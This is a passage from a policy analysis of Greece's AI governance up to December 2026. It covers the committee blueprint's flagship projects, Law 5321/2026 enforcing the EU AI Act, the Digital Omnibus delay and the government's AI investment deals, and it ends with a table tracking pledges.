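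India, which co-hosted the event with Gerapetritis, also took a softer line than Greece. Its foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, wanted an approach that "enables innovation while remaining conscious of its security implications". He stressed "democratic access to AI resources", trustworthy systems and economic growth in a post on X quoted in IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026). The post did not mention licences, sanctions or a monitoring body. Countries still trying to catch up in AI may see licensing as a way for those ahead to keep their advantage, much as Malawi's president had feared in 2024.

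A weaker agreement might attract more countries. Governments could start by sharing information about serious accidents or agreeing on common safety tests, and leave licences and penalties for later. Greece could help draft such an agreement, and it can push for stronger rules inside the EU, where it has a vote. Its influence at the Security Council will shrink when its two-year term ends on 31 December 2026.

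## What Greece has delivered by December 2026

Greece needs other governments to agree before international rules can change, but it can act alone at home. Its main result so far is a July 2026 law that lets Greek authorities enforce the EU AI Act. The six flagship projects have moved at very different speeds, and for some there is little public evidence of either progress or failure.

### Progress on the flagship projects

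The committee wanted Greece to become a model for managing public data and planning for AI, and the government has set up much of what this requires. Law 5188/2025 created a system for sharing public-sector data, according to *AI initiatives from Greece*, a list in the OECD's policy database. The Ministry of Digital Governance now has a Special Secretariat for AI and Data Governance, which resembles the Data and AI Office the committee proposed. Parliament added a regulatory sandbox in 2026.

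It is less clear whether Greece has the chief AI strategy officer that the committee wanted in the prime minister's office. *Greece Unveils Ambitious Blueprint to Lead AI Transformation* (Werner, 2024), updated in September 2025, reports that a new coordination office under the prime minister's general secretariat was overseeing all six projects. The article is on the blog of BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, and no official source appears to confirm this.

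It is also unclear whether the AI Center of Excellence, the planned graduate school and research institute, has opened. Werner reported that a "Hellenic Institute for AI and Ethics" opened in Thessaloniki in spring 2025, but there is no official confirmation. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, based on a 2024 survey, lists the planned institute with no start date or funding. The committee had asked for a special law and a substantial endowment, but there is no public evidence of either. Greece has an AI research unit, Archimedes, which pays for doctoral students and visiting researchers with €21 million from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. But it dates from 2021, three years before the blueprint. Its chief scientist is Daskalakis, the committee's chair.

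The OECD also has no start date or budget for the online education platform. Werner described a site on gov.gr, the government's web portal, with free courses in coding and basic AI skills. That would be useful, but the ministry has offered free online courses in digital skills since 2021. The committee wanted a more ambitious platform, where experts would earn money from their courses and users could enter competitions. Archimedes and several partners announced a national AI competition for school pupils in 2024, though apparently not as part of such a platform.

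Greece has made the most progress on its AI Factory, Pharos, which was among the first seven selected in the EU. Pharos has a budget of €30 million and will focus on health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability. GRNET, the state company that runs Greece's research network, lists Pharos among the projects it coordinates (GRNET, 2026). A 2025 law set up a separate company for the factory, and in July 2026 parliament was still adjusting the length of that company's first financial year.

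Pharos depends on the Daedalus supercomputer, which the committee had expected to be ready in 2025. The OECD puts its cost at €42 million, 65% of it from the recovery fund, and lists the project as running until 2026. It is unclear whether startups had begun to use the machine by December.

Work on Greek-language data has started too, mostly inside Pharos. The Athena Research Center, a public institute that includes Archimedes, leads the language work there. Greek research centres and the ministry have also joined two EU projects, LLMs4EU and LLM Bridge, which aim to make open language models work better in Greek. Both address the weakness the committee identified in systems such as ChatGPT. Neither is a shared data space with agreed licences, and only Werner mentions a pilot of one.

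### The Athens forum and the observatory

Werner also reported that Greece was preparing its first global AI ethics forum for March 2026 in Athens, with the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. No programme, guest list or closing statement appears to be public. The forum may have been cancelled or postponed, or the report may have been wrong. UNESCO's own *4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* was due to meet in Riyadh that September, according to its programme.

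The Greek government helped organise an AI event in March 2026, but it was in Brussels and dealt with applying the AI Act (NCSR Demokritos, 2026). The closest match in Athens is the Lyceum conference, which Mitsotakis had promised to support in 2024. CHS Greece's *The Lyceum Project 2026* describes it as an annual initiative and names the government's Special Secretariat of Foresight as a partner. The conference was scheduled for 19 and 20 June, was open to everyone and brought together academics, policymakers and artists. It covers part of what the committee wanted from a forum, although the organisers do not present it as the flagship project.

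The committee also wanted an observatory to track how AI affects democracy around the world. In July 2026 parliament created an AI Observatory inside the digital ministry, but with a different job. It will collect data on how Greece carries out its national AI strategy, look for new opportunities and publish reports on AI activity in the country. A government needs that information, but it won't show whether deepfakes are damaging elections.

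### Who enforces the AI Act

The Hellenic Parliament passed Law 5321/2026 on 16 July, the day Mitsotakis spoke on the Pnyx about AI's dangers. A parliamentary committee had considered the bill in four sittings over one week. The Communist Party and Course of Freedom, a small opposition party, voted against it in committee, while the other opposition parties reserved their position for the full debate, according to the committee's report (2026).

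*Greek Parliament Passes AI Regulation Law* (Carassava) reports that Greece was one of the first EU countries to complete such a framework. Greece was still late, because the AI Act required member states to name their authorities by August 2025.

The blueprint had called for a new, independent AI authority. Parliament instead gave most of the work to the existing data protection authority, which was already independent. It now supervises three groups of AI systems:

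- those that the AI Act bans
- high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, education, policing and migration
- those with transparency duties, such as chatbots and deepfake generators

Existing product regulators supervise AI built into goods such as toys. The telecoms regulator, EETT, approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems, runs the sandbox and has a new centre to give the other regulators technical help. Using existing regulators avoids the delay of creating a new authority, but an office that specialises in privacy must now also judge whether complex AI systems are safe.

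The data protection authority will assess high-risk AI systems for policing, migration and asylum before officials start using them, and will then supervise the same systems. This double role follows from the AI Act, and Greek law requires the authority to keep the two functions separate. Even so, the authority may find it hard to admit that it approved a faulty system.

### Complaints, penalties and public bodies

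Anyone who thinks an AI system breaks the rules can complain to the data protection authority, which forwards the case if another regulator is responsible. That regulator has 30 days to decide whether it is responsible, and 60 days from receiving the complaint to assess it and set a timetable. If it misses the second deadline, the data protection authority can give it ten more days and then take over. These limits should stop regulators from passing difficult complaints back and forth.

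Regulators can issue warnings, reprimands and orders, and impose the fines set by the AI Act. The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that ignores an order also risks repeated penalties of up to 2% of its average daily turnover. Regulators must publish the names of those they punish, and can charge them for the investigation. Companies can ask Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, to annul a penalty.

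Greek regulators can use the same measures against public bodies. Before a ministry, council or other public body starts using an AI system, it must enter the system in a central register and describe its purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Public bodies have until 31 December 2026 to register the systems they already use, as PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026) explains. The register is one of the law's most useful parts, because regulators can't check systems they don't know about. However, the article that creates it does not require the ministry to publish the entries.

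Parliament also required companies to get written permission before testing high-risk AI outside the sandbox. Under the AI Act, a company may treat 30 days without a reply from the regulator as approval, unless national law rules this out, as Greece's does.

Another article, on deepfakes, makes it a crime to remove the labels that mark content as AI-generated, punishable by prison and a fine. But the offence does not cover people who make a deepfake with software that never adds a label, as someone trying to disrupt an election probably would. Other laws may apply to them, if the police can find them.

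The authorities can use these powers effectively only if they have enough staff and money. Greece's State General Accounting Office (2026) expected the law to increase the data protection authority's costs but did not estimate by how much. It also gave no figure for the AI register or the Observatory, although it put the cost of another part of the same bill, an online register of parking spaces and access points for disabled people, at €59,200 a year before tax.

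The law also has little effect on the companies that worry Mitsotakis most. The European Commission, not Greece, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Greek authorities can act when someone uses such a model in a hiring tool or a fake video, but they can't control how OpenAI or Google trains the model.

### The EU delay and the Council of Europe treaty

The EU changed the timetable just as Greece was finishing its law. EU lawmakers adopted an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duties for high-risk systems had been due to start on 2 August. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI Act* (2026) reported that they will now start in 2027 and 2028, while supervision and most transparency duties began in August as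 planned.

The data protection authority has a large new area to supervise, but most of the rules for it do not apply yet. Mitsotakis has mentioned job applicants screened by software more than once, and most of the Act's safeguards for them will not apply until December 2027. The Greek register helps a little in the meantime, because public bodies must already describe the risks of the systems they use.

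It is unclear whether Greece supported the delay when negotiating with other member states. Support would fit the blueprint's advice to apply the Act in a business-friendly way, but it would be hard to reconcile with Mitsotakis's call for strict regulation two months later.

Greece's position on the Council of Europe's AI treaty is also unclear. The committee had recommended that the government consider ratifying it soon. Law 5321 does not ratify it, and ratification would need a separate act of parliament. It is unclear whether Greece's time on the Security Council has led to any resolution or formal statement on AI. The Arria-formula meeting it helped to organise in 2025 could not produce one.

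### Promoting AI

Mitsotakis has promoted AI as actively as he has warned about it. In February 2026 he met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and other industry leaders at a summit in New Delhi and presented Greece as a place to invest in AI infrastructure, according to Protothema's *Mitsotakis meets top AI leaders in New Delhi* (2026). That September he appealed to Greek founders and investors in San Francisco. It is too early to judge these meetings because investment can take years to follow.

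The government has signed agreements with at least two AI companies. In September 2025 it signed the "OpenAI for Greece" memorandum with OpenAI, which covers AI in schools and support for startups. On 28 May 2026, with Mitsotakis present, the digital ministry signed a memorandum with ElevenLabs, which makes software that produces realistic speech. It covers public services, tourism and the preservation of Greek dialects, and the Athena Research Center is also a partner (Athena Research Center, 2026). Such memoranda usually record intentions, so their value will depend on later contracts.

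The government is spending heavily on the computing and data that AI needs. By the end of 2025 the digital ministry had 109 projects under way, worth €3.3 billion, according to Protothema's *The digital transformation of 2025 in Greece* (2025). Many have little to do with AI, but one is digitising more than 1.1 billion pages of court, health, land and immigration records, which AI systems could later use as data. The government also plans an AI supercomputer in Kozani, in northern Greece, and regional branches of the AI Factory, according to Millet News' *Greece accelerates digital transformation in 2025*.

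Greek public bodies already use AI. *AI initiatives from Greece* reports that fourteen municipalities, with about 1.2 million residents, use a system called OpenCouncil to turn recordings of council meetings into searchable transcripts, which a person checks. Another programme uses AI to help manage public employees. Law 5321, which mainly regulates AI, also has an article on using AI to assess applications for state aid.

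In Dublin, Mitsotakis set a target for all civil servants to be familiar with AI within three to four years. Training would help officials spot an AI system's mistakes as well as use it. But "familiar" could mean anything from taking a one-hour course to using AI daily, so the government would need to define it before anyone could check whether the target had been met.

### Do the warnings and the promotion fit together?

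The government argues that a country can adopt AI both quickly and responsibly. At a technology exhibition in 2026, the digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, said responsible adoption would improve public services and make Greece more competitive, as described in Digital Watch's *Greece and the European Commission strengthen AI cooperation for public services*. In New Delhi, Mitsotakis said that AI combined with "ancestral intelligence", such as the works of Greek philosophers, would lead to a fairer and more prosperous future, according to Greek News Agenda's *Speech by Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis at the AI Impact Summit* (2026).

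A good practical argument for the government's approach is that officials who use AI learn where it fails and can then regulate it better. Using a voice system to read official information to blind people is also very different from faking a recording of a politician, even if the underlying technology is similar.

A government that wants a company's investment has a reason to treat it gently, and Mitsotakis has asked some of the companies he calls unaccountable to invest in Greece. The memorandum with ElevenLabs is a good test of how Greece handles this conflict, because he warned in 2023 that AI could cheaply imitate people's voices. Any public body that wants to use an ElevenLabs system must first register it and describe its risks. If officials fill in those entries carefully and regulators act on what they find, Greece's efforts to attract AI investment and to regulate AI can support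 each other.

### The pledges

The committee's recommendations count as pledges only if the government adopted them. Several of the pledges below have no deadline, so it is hard to show that the government has broken them.

| Pledge | Who made it, and when | Risk or adoption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI advisory committee | Mitsotakis, October 2023 | Both | Kept: it first met that month and reported in November 2024 |
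| Support the Lyceum conference | Mitsotakis, June 2024 | Risk | Kept: a government unit was a partner in 2026 |
| Build an AI Factory linked to Daedalus | Government, 2024 | Adoption | Partly kept: the company exists, but it is unclear whether startups can use Daedalus |
| Create a national AI observatory | Government, in the OECD's 2024 survey | Mainly adoption | Partly kept: parliament created it in July 2026, but it is unclear whether it has published anything |
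| Hold a global AI ethics forum in Athens in March 2026 | Greece, according to Werner, September 2025 | Risk | Unconfirmed: no evidence that it took place |
| Build an AI supercomputer in Kozani | Government, 2025 | Adoption | Not yet due |
| Work with ElevenLabs on public services, tourism and dialects | Digital ministry, May 2026 | Adoption | Not yet due: no known deadline |
| Run pilot projects with large AI companies | Mitsotakis, July 2026 | Adoption | Not yet due: no known deadline |
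| Register the AI systems that public bodies already use | Parliament, July 2026 | Risk | Not yet due: the deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| Make maritime security, including new technology, a priority of the October Security Council presidency | Mitsotakis, September 2026 | Risk | Kept: the Council held a debate on 29 October |
| Make all civil servants familiar with AI within three to four years | Mitsotakis, in Dublin | Adoption | Not yet due |
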